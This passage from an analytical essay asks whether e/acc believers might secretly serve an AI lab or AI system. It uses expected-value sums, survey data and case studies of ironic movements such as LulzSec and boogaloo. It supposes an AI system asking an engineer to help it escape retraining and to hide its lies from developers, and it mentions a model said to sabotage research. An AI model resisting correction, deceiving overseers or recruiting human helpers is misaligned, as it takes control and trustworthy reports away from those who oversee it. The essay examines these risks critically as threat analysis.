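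Taking instructions is harder to reconcile with the doctrine. According to Verdon, e/acc has no formal organization, he should not control it, and anyone who dislikes part of it is free to leave and start a rival version. He contrasts this with cults, which usually don't let people leave. A believer who wanted to take secret orders would have to get them from outside the movement, perhaps from a company, a government or an AI system. Verdon's warnings about concentrated power are a reason to distrust any of these.

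Leaking is therefore the crime that best fits the doctrine, because it takes power from one party and gives it to everyone. A leaker takes no orders and has to keep the plan secret only until the files are released. Someone willing to do that may be unwilling to spend years guarding another party's secrets.

### What delay might cost

The best argument for a large sacrifice is that people would lose out if technology were delayed. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we have a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilization could support. Andreessen makes the duty sound even more urgent by calling it a form of murder when people die because the AI that could have saved them was blocked.

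With the illustrative figures above, AI would save a life about every three seconds, and each person saved would gain thirty years. Ten years in prison would mean the engineer lost at most a third of that. His crime would do more good than harm if it brought AI forward by little more than a second. If he also counted people who have not been born yet, an even smaller speed-up would be enough.

This calculation assumes that the engineer knows what his crime will achieve. In reality it might achieve nothing, or it might cause a scandal that slows AI down. A better estimate would be:

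expected lives saved = lives saved per day × (chance of success × days gained − chance of backlash × days lost)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the crime brings AI forward by one day, and a 1 percent chance that it leads to a law that delays AI by thirty days. The engineer should expect to gain 0.1 days and lose 0.3 days, a net loss of about 5,500 lives. If the chance of such a law is only 0.2 percent, he should expect to save about 1,100 lives instead. Nobody could reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.2 percent chance in advance, yet the difference determines whether the crime looks heroic or terrible. Raising the stakes does not help, because it increases the possible losses as well as the gains.

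Verdon refuses to put a number on the chance that AI will kill everyone, because in a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially until nobody can predict the outcome. An engineer trying to predict how a crime would affect the whole AI industry would face the same problem.

Bayeslord is even more hostile to this way of thinking. According to diyhpl.us, in the 2023 conversation he blamed the disaster involving Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed the previous November, on the arrogance of planning far ahead and betting on unlikely outcomes. A believer who went to prison because of an expected-value calculation would be reasoning much more like an effective altruist, as the founders picture one, than like the founders themselves.

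Secrecy makes mistakes more likely. If a hundred engineers could each commit the same crime, and each privately judged whether it would do good, ninety-nine might correctly decide against it and the most optimistic one would still go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Discussing the plan with the others might show that engineer he was wrong, but a covert helper can discuss it only with his master, who wants him to do it.

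The engineer also has to compare the crime with his best legal alternative. Even with the smaller chance of backlash, the crime would bring AI forward by only about an hour on average. If an honest career designing better chips would bring it forward by two hours, the crime is the worse choice, and a prison sentence would probably end that career as well. Verdon's own advice, to do whatever most helps civilization up the Kardashev scale, also favors the career in that case. Breaking the law would be the better choice only for someone who could achieve more by it than through any legal career, such as an engineer with rare access.

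All these sums leave out the possibility that faster AI kills everyone. On the same assumptions, the benefit of getting AI a day sooner would disappear if the crime raised the chance of human extinction by about one in 300,000. That figure counts only people alive now. Counting future generations makes the risk matter more, since a day's delay would harm them very little and extinction would mean that they never exist. Most e/acc supporters would reply that the risk is negligible, but they would have to be extremely sure of that, and Verdon says nobody can calculate the risk.

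### Three requests to an engineer

So far the engineer has been working to speed up AI in general. An AI system with aims of its own might ask for help that would not speed up AI, or that would harm people. Most of us would refuse to side with a machine against human beings, partly because we are human. A post-humanist like Verdon cannot rely on that reason, because he has no special loyalty to living cells.

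He could still refuse because the machine was lying, because it was trying to rule alone, or because killing people is wrong. A commenter on LessWrong's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called it a smear to say that people with post-humanist premises would accept a murderous AI, and added that Verdon does not expect one. Lacking one reason to refuse also does not give him a reason to help. Someone who feels no loyalty to his country does not spy for its enemies for that reason alone, though he may be easier to recruit if he needs money or wants revenge.

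If the engineer worked at an AI laboratory and sincerely believed in e/acc, his answer to a request for secret help would depend on which part of the doctrine he cared about most. He might want intelligence to spread in any form, as post-humanists do. He might mainly oppose central control, or want abundance for human beings, as Garry Tan does. Many supporters combine these views, but the answers are clearer if we take each view separately.

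| Request | Post-humanist | Opponent of central control | Supporter of human abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help continue a banned training run in secret | Yes, if the ban is worldwide and permanent | Yes, if the ban creates a monopoly and everyone gets the results | No |
| Help an AI system avoid retraining | Nothing definite | No | No |
| Keep an AI system's misconduct secret | No | No | No |

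In the first case, a new law bans the engineer's training run, and his managers want to carry on in secret. A supporter of human abundance can fight the law in court, lobby against it or vote for people who will repeal it. He has little reason to risk prison unless he takes Andreessen's remark about murder literally. A post-humanist could do all of this too, and if the ban covered only one country, he could move. But a permanent worldwide ban would close off the future he most wants and leave him nowhere to move.

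An opponent of central control would care who could still use powerful AI under a ban. If the government kept its own systems, the result might resemble the tyranny that Verdon says he would rather die than see. Verdon told Manifold that enforcing a ban would require watching "every person in a basement," and that some group would always rebel. He also thinks a pause agreed between America and China would fail because of secret cheating. These are predictions, and he did not tell anyone to join the rebels, but a person who expects others to cheat may feel foolish for obeying. Even so, a secret run that benefited only that person's employer would create another concentration of power, so the person would have reason to insist on publishing the results.

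In the second case, the laboratory plans to retrain an AI system to change its behavior, and the system asks the engineer to help it stay as it is. Some e/acc ideas seem to favor helping. Verdon wants human culture to support the persistence of machines. Amjad, citing the physicist David Deutsch, suggested in the 2023 conversation that it might be immoral to create a general AI and imprison or enslave it.

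But Verdon also thinks death is useful. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a king who never died would be a problem, because societies need new people and ideas to adapt. He does not think he needs to last forever himself. By that reasoning, an AI system has no right to stay as it is, and retraining may be how a better version replaces it. The doctrine therefore gives a post-humanist no definite answer.

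An opponent of central control has a clearer reason to refuse, since he wants AI systems to keep changing in response to competition. Verdon compares this process to the domestication of wolves into dogs that people could live with. The engineer might hesitate if he thought the laboratory was retraining the system to silence it. Verdon favors free speech for language models and says people should listen when the models make good points about how to run civilization. But an engineer who agreed could say so openly and would not need to interfere with the retraining.

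In the third case, an AI system has lied to its developers and asks the engineer to keep the lie secret. Verdon's case against regulation depends on people finding out about failures. He says whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, customers will avoid unreliable systems, and independent auditors will emerge to test them. An engineer who hid the lie would undermine all three checks. Verdon also told Manifold that Anthropic had set a very bad precedent because, as he described it, its Fable model quietly sabotaged knowledge about machine learning, so he could hardly approve of hiding another system's deception.

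For tactical reasons, the engineer might still be tempted to keep quiet as the AI system had asked, even if he felt no loyalty to it. He might fear that a scandal would help the "doomers" pass a law against AI. On the illustrative figures above, a law that delayed AI by a month would lead to more than 800,000 deaths. Silence also takes less nerve than theft, because he could tell himself that he was only waiting for a better time to report the problem.

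## How many people belong, and what the label predicts

How often an engineer like this might turn up depends partly on how many people belong to e/acc. Nobody knows that number, because the movement has no membership roll. Anyone can join by adding "e/acc" to a social media profile, and everyone who does so counts as a label-holder, whatever they believe or would do. The available measures are indirect, and most date from 2022 and 2023.

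### Followers, listeners and parties

The movement was tiny in 2022. Know Your Meme's entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* lists posts from that year that drew around 200 likes each, and the founders' audio chats began with fewer than ten listeners. By December 2023, some of the chats drew up to 10,000 listeners and Verdon's Beff Jezos account had 67,100 followers, according to Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*. Santiago Cortés saw "e/acc" mostly on the profiles of ordinary users, who perhaps hoped to share some of the famous investors' glamour.

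These figures measure attention better than belief. A follower may be a critic, a reporter or someone who likes the jokes, and a listener may stay for only five minutes. Other listeners come back every week, so adding up the audiences would count them repeatedly. The figures could also undercount believers, since a person can agree with the founders' post without following anyone or changing a profile.

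Party attendance is also an unreliable measure of membership. In November 2023 hundreds of people filled a three-story San Francisco nightclub for what *The Automation Race*, Roose's newspaper column from the following month, called a coming-out bash for the movement. But some may have come because OpenAI had held a developer conference a few blocks away that day, or because the musician Grimes was the DJ. Grimes said she deeply disagreed with e/acc and had come to play in "enemy territory," according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. An AI engineer told Dodds about a smaller gathering he had organized, with about 65 guests. That number may be a better guide to how many people in one city would attend for the ideas alone, though some may have come to meet the well-known founders and investors among the guests.

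Roose also mentions hackathons in the Bay Area and beyond, but doesn't say how many people attended. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for people to have more children, looked into e/acc in the hope of finding allies. He told Dodds in early 2024 that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. He was wrong about the meetings, but he did have trouble finding anyone to work with.

People who use the label also differ a good deal from one another. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven sub-labels by the end of 2023. In an informal Twitter poll described in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, adherents split about evenly between left and right. Such a poll reaches only people who happen to see it, and nobody can check who answered. But if it was roughly accurate, you could predict almost nothing about how someone voted from their use of the label in 2023.

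### Whether the movement "barely exists"

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, wrote in 2026 that she suspected e/acc "barely exists." She had been discussing whom the makers of a planned documentary should interview on the e/acc side, and had watched another film, *The AI Doc*, in which Verdon got perhaps more screen time than any other optimist. She could think of very few other notable adherents. The three or so she had spoken to each held their own unorthodox views, and she could not find a worldview they shared.

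Grace thinks other people make the movement look bigger than it is. People who worry about AI find e/acc so upsetting that they keep thinking about it. Journalists want an opponent for the AI safety researchers, and Beff Jezos makes a better story than the real opposition. She pictures the real opposition as a man at OpenAI who has heard a bit about AI risk and hasn't got around to thinking about it, because it sounds annoying. Trolls then adopt the label because e/acc makes such a good villain.

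Three conversations are not much evidence, and someone known for studying AI risk may not meet many e/acc supporters. Several people who replied to Grace disagreed with her. One, who considered himself an adherent, said he knew quite a few others on X, not all of whom used the name. Another recalled large meetups in London that had since stopped, although smaller ones continued under different names. If he is right, the movement has shrunk, at least in London.

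Roose reports that officials in Washington were warning about the movement's growing influence by late 2023, which is another kind of evidence against Grace. But this also fits her explanation, since officials hear about e/acc from the same journalists as everyone else.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as belonging. Thousands of people have probably used the label at some time, but those who have read the founders' post, accept its argument and would give up anything for it could number in the hundreds or fewer. Grace's point about trolls matters here because trolls who adopt the label add only to the first number.

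### How many sympathizers work in AI

A person can want AI to advance quickly without having heard of Beff Jezos. Serving the cause in secret requires access, so the opinions of people who build AI matter more than the size of the movement's Twitter following. Researchers have surveyed those opinions several times.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic for humanity's future. About 16 percent chose "much faster," 23 percent "somewhat faster," 27 percent the current speed, 30 percent somewhat slower, and 5 percent much slower. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, but the journal version of the paper reports that most groups of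 researchers responded at similar rates.

A team at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, with 4,260 usable responses. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29 percent agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and about four in ten disagreed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) adds that 51 percent thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and that these people were much more likely to want it quickly. Believers in e/acc also hold these two opinions together, but the combination is common among researchers, most of whom have probably never used the label.

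People can agree that AI should come quickly, and so support accelerationist policy (fast development with few rules), without feeling strongly about it. In the same survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing about AI worried each person most, which gives a hint of how strongly people felt. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only about 1 percent (fewer than forty) named the possibility that progress would slow or stall. Anyone who shared Andreessen's view that delay is a form of murder would presumably have given that answer.

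Neither survey provides much evidence about the laboratories. The London team had a response rate of 7.6 percent, and 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts that separated industry from academia and let them say that we should develop more powerful systems "as fast as possible." The figure for people in industry who preferred rapid development is 36. This must be a percentage, because fewer than twenty people from industry took part, so it represents about half a dozen people.

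None of these researchers asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, so the number of successionists with access is unknown. Field came closest, asking whether some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare of their own that we should care about, and 57 percent of those surveyed agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 4.3 and people in industry 3.2. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, but the result suggests that sympathy for machines may be most common among the people e/acc calls doomers.

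The people with the most access have become more worried since then. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies (Willison later put the number at 1,324) signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if this became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a slowdown at the time. But by September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer," according to *Labs are begging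 for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026).

People who wanted to go faster had no reason to sign, and the companies have many more employees than the statement has signatures. Some employees certainly sympathized with e/acc, and one at OpenAI designed the movement's logo. After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 770 employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and an anonymous source told a reporter that almost all of them were of the e/acc mindset. This is hard to believe, because employees had plenty of ordinary reasons to want Altman back, including their jobs and the value of their shares, so their threat to quit isn't evidence that they shared e/acc's beliefs.

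### From opinion to action

Even a perfect survey of opinion wouldn't measure how many people would act on their views. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political radicalization, treat opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then those who sympathize with it, then those who think illegal or violent acts for it are justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid goes from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. Someone can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

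McCauley and Moskalenko's main evidence comes from polls of Muslims in Western countries after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few percent typically said that suicide bombing in defense of Islam could be justified. In the United States and Britain, that came to tens of thousands of people, but only hundreds took part in terrorism. They conclude that about 99 percent of people with radical opinions never act on them. They also describe people who act without radical opinions, because they want revenge, excitement or status, or because someone they love is already involved.

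I would be cautious about applying the 99 percent figure to e/acc. Killing strangers repels most people far more than copying a file or keeping quiet about a test result, so a larger share of believers might be willing to do those things. But covert service goes on for years, while a bombing is over in a day, and that could make fewer people willing. The figure is more useful for deciding where to start counting. A researcher who thinks AI should be developed as quickly as possible is only a sympathizer. Believing it right to break the law for faster AI would put them higher up, but nobody has asked researchers or people who use the e/acc label whether they believe that.

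### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 20,000 label-holders, that 5 percent of them have access to something a secret master would want, and that 1 in 1,000 of those would be willing to serve. Then:

expected number willing = label-holders × share with access × share willing = 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1

If each of the 1,000 people with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing, the expected number of willing people is one, but the chance that there is at least one is about 63 percent. The chance that all of them are unwilling is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent.

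All three inputs are guesses. The first would be about right if just under a third of Verdon's followers in late 2023 had used the label, but no one has counted. The share with access is unknown too, and many label-holders are probably students, investors or programmers who have never been inside an AI laboratory. One way to arrive at 1 in 1,000 is to suppose that a tenth of label-holders think breaking the law for the cause is justified, and that one in a hundred of those would act, as McCauley and Moskalenko found with other causes. Nobody has measured that tenth either. Changing the guesses changes the answer enormously:

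| Label-holders | Share with access | Willing, of those with access | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

If Grace is right about the size of the movement, the last row is the most realistic. Willing people may also fail at the job. In Herbig's study of spies, just over a quarter lasted five years. If the same share of willing people with the label could last that long, the 63 percent in the original example would fall to about 24 percent.

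Suppose a security officer notices "e/acc" on an employee's profile. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 employees without the label would be willing to serve in secret, and that label-holders are ten times as likely to be willing. That would be a strong effect, but still only 1 in 1,000 label-holders would be willing, so an officer who treated every label-holder as a willing helper would be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

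The officer would also miss most of the people he was looking for. Suppose 20,000 people have access and 1,000 of them have the label. On these figures, we should expect one willing person among those 1,000 and 1.9 among the other 19,000, so about two-thirds of the willing people would not have the label.

The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess, but the record of espionage offers a rough check. Well over three million people held a US security clearance at some point between 1990 and 2015. Herbig counts 67 spies from those years, so even if all of them had held a clearance, known spies would make up fewer than 1 in 45,000 clearance holders. The true share of willing people must be higher, because some spies are never caught and most willing people are never asked. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean at least three willing people who were never caught or never asked for every known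 spy, which is possible.

The least certain of these figures is how strongly the label predicts willingness to take secret risks for a cause. People who use it could be ten times as likely as others to be willing, twice as likely or no more likely. They could even be less likely, because people who announce their views to thousands of strangers may be poorly suited to secrecy. Anyone who did decide to serve in secret could also delete the label in seconds, and would have good reason to.

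## Whether an ironic movement can produce serious sacrifice

Someone who puts "e/acc" on a profile may be stating a belief, joking, or both, which is one reason the label predicts so little about what that person would do. Members of other movements that began as jokes have gone to prison, and some have killed people, so an ironic tone is only weak evidence that a movement's members would not make serious sacrifices for it.

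### How the movement jokes

According to The New Atlantis, Verdon called the tweet that announced e/acc a "shitpost," meaning a deliberately silly or low-quality post meant to amuse or annoy. The tweet described the movement as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere." At about the same time, according to Know Your Meme, he and two other users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys." Within three weeks, another user was joking about a design for the movement's flag.

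Verdon's pseudonym, Beff Jezos, swaps the initials of Amazon's founder, and the account's picture was a cartoon of an intergalactic Jeff Bezos. Verdon calls Bezos one of the best entrepreneurs of all time, though the pseudonym sounds like mockery. Fortune (2023) explained that "Beff Jezos" was not a real name in an article about Verdon's serious view that billionaires deserve their power. He compared their wealth to "proof-of-stake voting," a system in which people who own more of a cryptocurrency get more say in running it.

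The insults are less ambiguous. Besides "doomers" and "decels," people around the movement complain of "safetycels," which takes its ending from "incel," and "wagies," who collect a paycheck at a big company without thinking about what it is for. Verdon speaks of a "decel mind virus." Supporters and critics also make fun of the "e/acc" label. Santiago Cortés quotes one tweet that reads "name 10 e/acc forks" and another in which such labels are called "pronouns for tech people."

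Some of the jokes are about being a cult. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that members talk about thermodynamics as their god and sometimes do cult-like things, but have no ceremonies or robes. Fridman replied, "Not yet," and Verdon agreed.

Much of this is calculated. Verdon told Fridman that the movement engineers "high memetic fitness packets of information," meaning posts designed to spread a message widely. He said that Twitter rewards polarization and that the founders set out to polarize the technology industry to start an argument within it. When Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said his persona was so intense because algorithms amplify intensity.

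The style has also done the cause some harm. Reason quotes detractors who called the persona "unhinged" and "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse." In March 2023 Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out," and that people at nonprofits were frightened and were pressing the government to regulate AI.

### Irony and post-irony

A speaker is being ironic when he says one thing and means another, often the opposite, and expects at least some listeners to notice. Wikipedia's *Post-irony* defines post-irony as a state in which earnest and ironic intentions become muddled. The word can also mean a return from irony to earnestness, which the novelist David Foster Wallace hoped for in literature. Verdon uses "meta-irony" for staying on the boundary where "we're not sure if they're serious or not." This is close to the first sense of post-irony, except that Verdon makes it sound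 deliberate, while a post-ironic person may no longer know whether he is serious.

The confusion comes from layered irony. Suppose someone posts "All hail the thermodynamic god." Read literally, this is worship. With one layer of irony, the writer is mocking people who worship technology. With two, he is mocking e/acc's critics by playing the cultist they accuse him of being. He is then back on the side of e/acc, and may well believe that physics gives civilization a direction. Each layer reverses the one beneath it, so readers can't tell what the writer thinks unless they know how many layers there are.

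*Ironies of Web 2.0* (2019), an essay on humor in digital media, describes irony that works through double and triple negation. It argues that online platforms give new technical support to an ambiguity that language always had. Friends in a room can see the speaker's face and remember what he said last week, but a stranger who reads the same words in a feed can't. The philosopher Grimwood similarly argues that what irony can do in politics depends on the medium in which people interpret it.

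### Exit, cover or gateway

Irony may weaken commitment because it lets people back out. Someone who has only half-jokingly said he would die for a cause can drop it without embarrassment, and his friends cannot hold him to it. In *Rediscovering Irony*, Rao argues that irony in general is a check on what he calls cancerous sincerity, emphasizing the "cult" in "culture." He thinks people have overvalued sincerity since at least 2008. If he is right, a movement that jokes about being a cult is less likely to become one.

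Irony may also hide existing commitment. People who mean every word can joke so that outsiders will dismiss them and employers will leave them alone. *On the Problem of Reactionary Nonsense at the Bottom of the Web* describes users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, who couch ritual displays of hostility in "ironic" humor. Zaghis (2026), in *V.I.B.E*, similarly complains that well-funded political campaigns use cute and mystical language as camouflage. Verdon claims that e/acc's early jokes were camouflage for "deep truths."

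The remaining possibility is that irony draws people in until they mean what they say. *Schrödinger's Joke* (Stoner, 2023) calls shared inside jokes a key tool of radicalization in the alt-right, a loose white nationalist movement that grew up online. A newcomer learns the jokes because they are funny, and making them shows that he belongs. By then he has spent months among people who hold the beliefs the jokes are about. Because he has never had to decide whether he agrees, he never reaches a point where he might refuse.

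These accounts predict different things about anyone who ends up paying a serious price.

| | Irony as exit | Irony as cover | Irony as gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts serious costs | Almost nobody | People with an older creed or grievance | Regulars, including some who once had no interest in politics |
| What they believed before joining | Little | Much the same as now | Something milder, or nothing |
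| What they do when caught | Say it was a joke, and cooperate | Behave like other believers in that creed | Depends on how far they had gone |

All three could be true of different people in one chat room. Cover and gateway are especially hard for an outsider to tell apart, since both end with a believer who jokes. They differ in when the person started to believe, so testing them requires evidence about people's lives before they joined.

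### Seventy-five fascists

The best-known evidence for the gateway is *From Memes to Infowars*, a 2018 study by Evans for Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public and leaked material. The study traces how 75 fascist activists came to their views. It draws on hundreds of thousands of leaked messages from white supremacist servers on Discord, a chat service, where members told one another how they had been "red-pilled." The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill to see the world as it really is.

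Thirty-nine of the 75 (52 percent) credited the internet. Many said they had at first absorbed racism, sexism or antisemitism only "ironically," according to Raw Story's *American fascists explain how 'ironic racism' acted as a gateway* (2018). But they also named videos, talk-show hosts and political events, and many listed several causes. They mentioned YouTube more than any other website, and often started with commentators much milder than the ones they ended up admiring.

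Everyone in the study was already a fascist, so it helps show how many fascists started with jokes, but not how many people who hear the jokes become fascists. Evans was aware of this and wrote that millions of people had seen ironic racism without "going on to don a swastika armband." Suppose a million people saw the jokes and 1,000 of them became activists. Even if every one of those activists had started with a joke, 999 of every 1,000 people who saw the jokes went no further. These figures would be evidence that the jokes had an effect only if similar people who never saw them became activists less often.

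Activists' memories may also be unreliable. Karas (2025), in *Red pill stories*, analyzed 40 such accounts from 34 organizers, members and supporters of Patriotic Alternative, a British neo-Nazi group. The accounts closely resembled one another. The teller starts out ignorant or disillusioned, an event or video sets him searching, he watches more and more extreme material, and he finally joins the struggle. Members often referred to each other's stories and remarked on how far their own departed from the usual pattern. They also reinterpreted their pasts. One man who had been homeless now blamed this on immigration and on local officials' prejudice against white people. A recruit who learns that fascists typically begin with ironic jokes may come to remember his own past that way.

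Read with that caution, the British accounts suggest that members were persuaded mostly by long exposure to serious material, though a joke may have first attracted them. Of the 40 accounts, 33 mention social media and 27 mention YouTube. The two productions that members cited most often each run for more than five hours. "When you listen to the ideas it gets through and through," said one organizer. Marwick and Furl (2025) also describe the adoption of far-right beliefs as ongoing socialization through repeated exposure, and they reject the idea that such material can change someone's mind instantly.

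Not everyone joins such a movement through its jokes. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* (2018) used the accounts of 74 members of a white nationalist forum, and found that some had arrived through online trolling culture and others through an older tradition of pseudo-scientific racism, in which the ideology came before the memes.

### Anonymous and LulzSec

Anonymous grew out of pranks on 4chan in the 2000s. Its members did things "for the lulz," meaning for laughs, usually at someone else's expense. In 2008 they turned on the Church of Scientology, at first mostly for fun, and thousands of people eventually protested outside its buildings in Guy Fawkes masks. In December 2010 they attacked the websites of PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents. Anyone could take part by downloading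 a simple program that flooded a website with traffic. The program did not hide the user's internet address, and in July 2011 the FBI arrested 14 people over the attack on PayPal. Thirteen later pleaded guilty, most on terms that kept them out of prison.

This seems to lead people into crime, at least small crimes. Joining took a few clicks and felt like a prank or a sit-in, and many who joined didn't know what they were risking. Their arrests are therefore weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice, because they hadn't knowingly accepted the risk.

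LulzSec was a splinter group of about six hackers that spent 50 days in the spring of 2011 breaking into companies and government agencies and boasting about it on Twitter. After the American broadcaster PBS showed a documentary about WikiLeaks that the group disliked, LulzSec put a story on the PBS website saying that the rapper Tupac Shakur, murdered in 1996, was living in New Zealand. The story was a joke with a political motive, and no observer could have said whether the joke or the politics mattered more to the hackers.

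Its leader, known as Sabu, was Hector Monsegur, an unemployed 28-year-old in New York. FBI agents came to his apartment on June 7, 2011, and he agreed to cooperate almost at once. He went back online under their supervision and spent months helping them identify his friends. Prosecutors said he helped find eight co-conspirators and prevent or limit at least 300 attacks. Sentencing guidelines suggested more than 20 years, but in 2014 a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served.

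Jeremy Hammond, a hacker in Chicago, was one of the people Monsegur helped catch. In December 2011 Hammond and others broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and took millions of emails, which WikiLeaks published. He pleaded guilty without cooperating and told the court he had acted on principle. In November 2013 a judge sentenced him to ten years, the most his plea allowed. In 2019, with his release approaching, prosecutors called him before a grand jury in Virginia. He refused to testify, and a judge jailed him for contempt, which added about five months to his time in custody.

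At first sight, Monsegur took the exit and Hammond had been serious all along. Hammond does fit the cover explanation well, although he used little cover. He was an anarchist who had gone to demonstrations for years, and he had already served a two-year sentence for hacking a conservative group's website in 2005, before Anonymous had much of a political agenda. Anonymous gave him partners and an audience for beliefs he already held.

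Monsegur is a weaker example of the exit than he seems, because he was raising two young cousins whose mother was in prison, and he stood to lose them. Nothing suggests that he had lost his belief in the cause or never had any, and by his own account he had been hacking for political reasons since he was a teenager. Many earnest revolutionaries have also talked to the police for their children's sake. The two men differed in age, dependents and experience of prison, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of joking.

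The younger members of LulzSec are better evidence that an ironic movement can be a gateway to serious sacrifice. Jake Davis, the group's spokesman, was an isolated 18-year-old in the Shetland Islands when the police arrested him. Within a few years, he had made his friends, formed his politics and committed his crimes online. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence. However, he had been involved in LulzSec for only weeks.

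Hammond was willing and, once caught, steady, but he could not keep a secret, as covert service requires. Over months of chat he mentioned past arrests, his time in prison and his habit of taking food from dumpsters, which the FBI used to identify him. He also did not know whom he was working with. He said he had never heard of Stratfor until Monsegur brought it up, and he copied the stolen files to a server the FBI controlled. A false flag is easy in a joking, anonymous movement because members don't expect to know each other's names.

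### The boogaloo scene

The boogaloo movement takes its name from *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, a 1984 breakdancing film that became a byword for needless sequels. Users of 4chan's weapons board called an imagined second American civil war "Civil War 2: Electric Boogaloo." People changed the word to "big igloo" and "big luau" to get around moderators, and in 2020 men came to protests carrying rifles and wearing Hawaiian shirts. Most wanted fewer gun laws and hated the police and federal agents. Some were white supremacists, while others marched for Black Lives Matter.

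Steven Carrillo was an Air Force sergeant in California. On May 29, 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, he fired from a van at a guard post outside the federal building in Oakland, killing a security officer, David Patrick Underwood, and wounding another. Prosecutors say a boogaloo contact in Minneapolis messaged him hours later to suggest attacking police buildings, and that Carrillo replied, "I did better lol." Eight days after the shooting, he ambushed sheriff's deputies who had come looking for him and killed one, Sergeant Damon Gutzwiller. He wrote "boog" on a car in his own blood. In 2022, a federal judge sentenced him to 41 years, and a state judge sentenced him to life without parole.

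Irony plainly did not stop Carrillo from killing, and he was still joking after he had killed someone. It is less clear whether the joking led him to kill. In his federal plea he said that he had adopted an anti-government ideology in the months before the attack, which is consistent with irony being a gateway to violence. But he was a trained soldier who already disliked the government, his wife had died by suicide two years earlier, and the protests gave him both an occasion and cover. He had also gone well beyond sharing memes by joining the Grizzly Scouts, a militia that met in person to train with weapons.

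The rest of the militia reacted differently. They had trained with Carrillo for a civil war, but when he appeared to have started one, they protected themselves. According to prosecutors, he messaged them for help as the deputies closed in, and nobody came. One member told him to wipe his phone, and the government later charged four members with destroying evidence.

A second boogaloo case comes closer to serving a master. In the summer of 2020 Michael Solomon and Benjamin Teeter, who had met through the scene and gone armed to Minneapolis, offered to work as mercenaries for Hamas. They supplied gun silencers to a man they thought was a senior member but who worked for the FBI, and they hoped to spend the money they earned on recruits and a training camp. Solomon was sentenced to three years in prison and Teeter to four. Neither was attached to Hamas's religion or its war with Israel, but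 they thought they shared an enemy with it. A believer in faster AI could reason similarly about an AI system whose aims he did not share, if it promised to help him against a government that was holding the technology back. But the FBI provided the master for Solomon and Teeter, who might never have found one on their own.

There is no authoritative count of boogaloo arrests. News reports from 2020 and 2021 describe a few dozen, many for weapons offenses and some of people who had not planned violence. In the spring of 2020, boogaloo groups on Facebook had tens of thousands of members in total. If 30,000 people had joined and the police arrested 40, that would be one in 750. This figure is crude because it includes people who joined to laugh or to watch and leaves out anyone who got away with a crime. But it comes from a scene whose favorite joke was about shooting federal agents and whose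 members often owned guns.

The audience also matters. *Memes, Radicalisation, and the Promotion of Violence on Chan Sites*, by Crawford, Keen and Suarez-Tangil, describes forums (4chan is the best known) where far-right attackers have posted manifestos and final messages. In parts of these sites, users treat violence as both trivial and glorious, so an attacker who posts there knows that someone will applaud. Covert service offers no such reward because other people don't know about it.

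### NAFO

The North Atlantic Fella Organization, or NAFO, is a joke movement that involves no crime. Kamil Dyszewski, a Polish internet user, started it in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He drew cartoon Shiba Inu dogs for people who gave money to the Georgian Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers fighting for Ukraine. The cartoons' owners, who call themselves "fellas," then joined in mocking Russian diplomats on Twitter. That summer Ukraine's defense minister used one of the cartoons as his profile picture.

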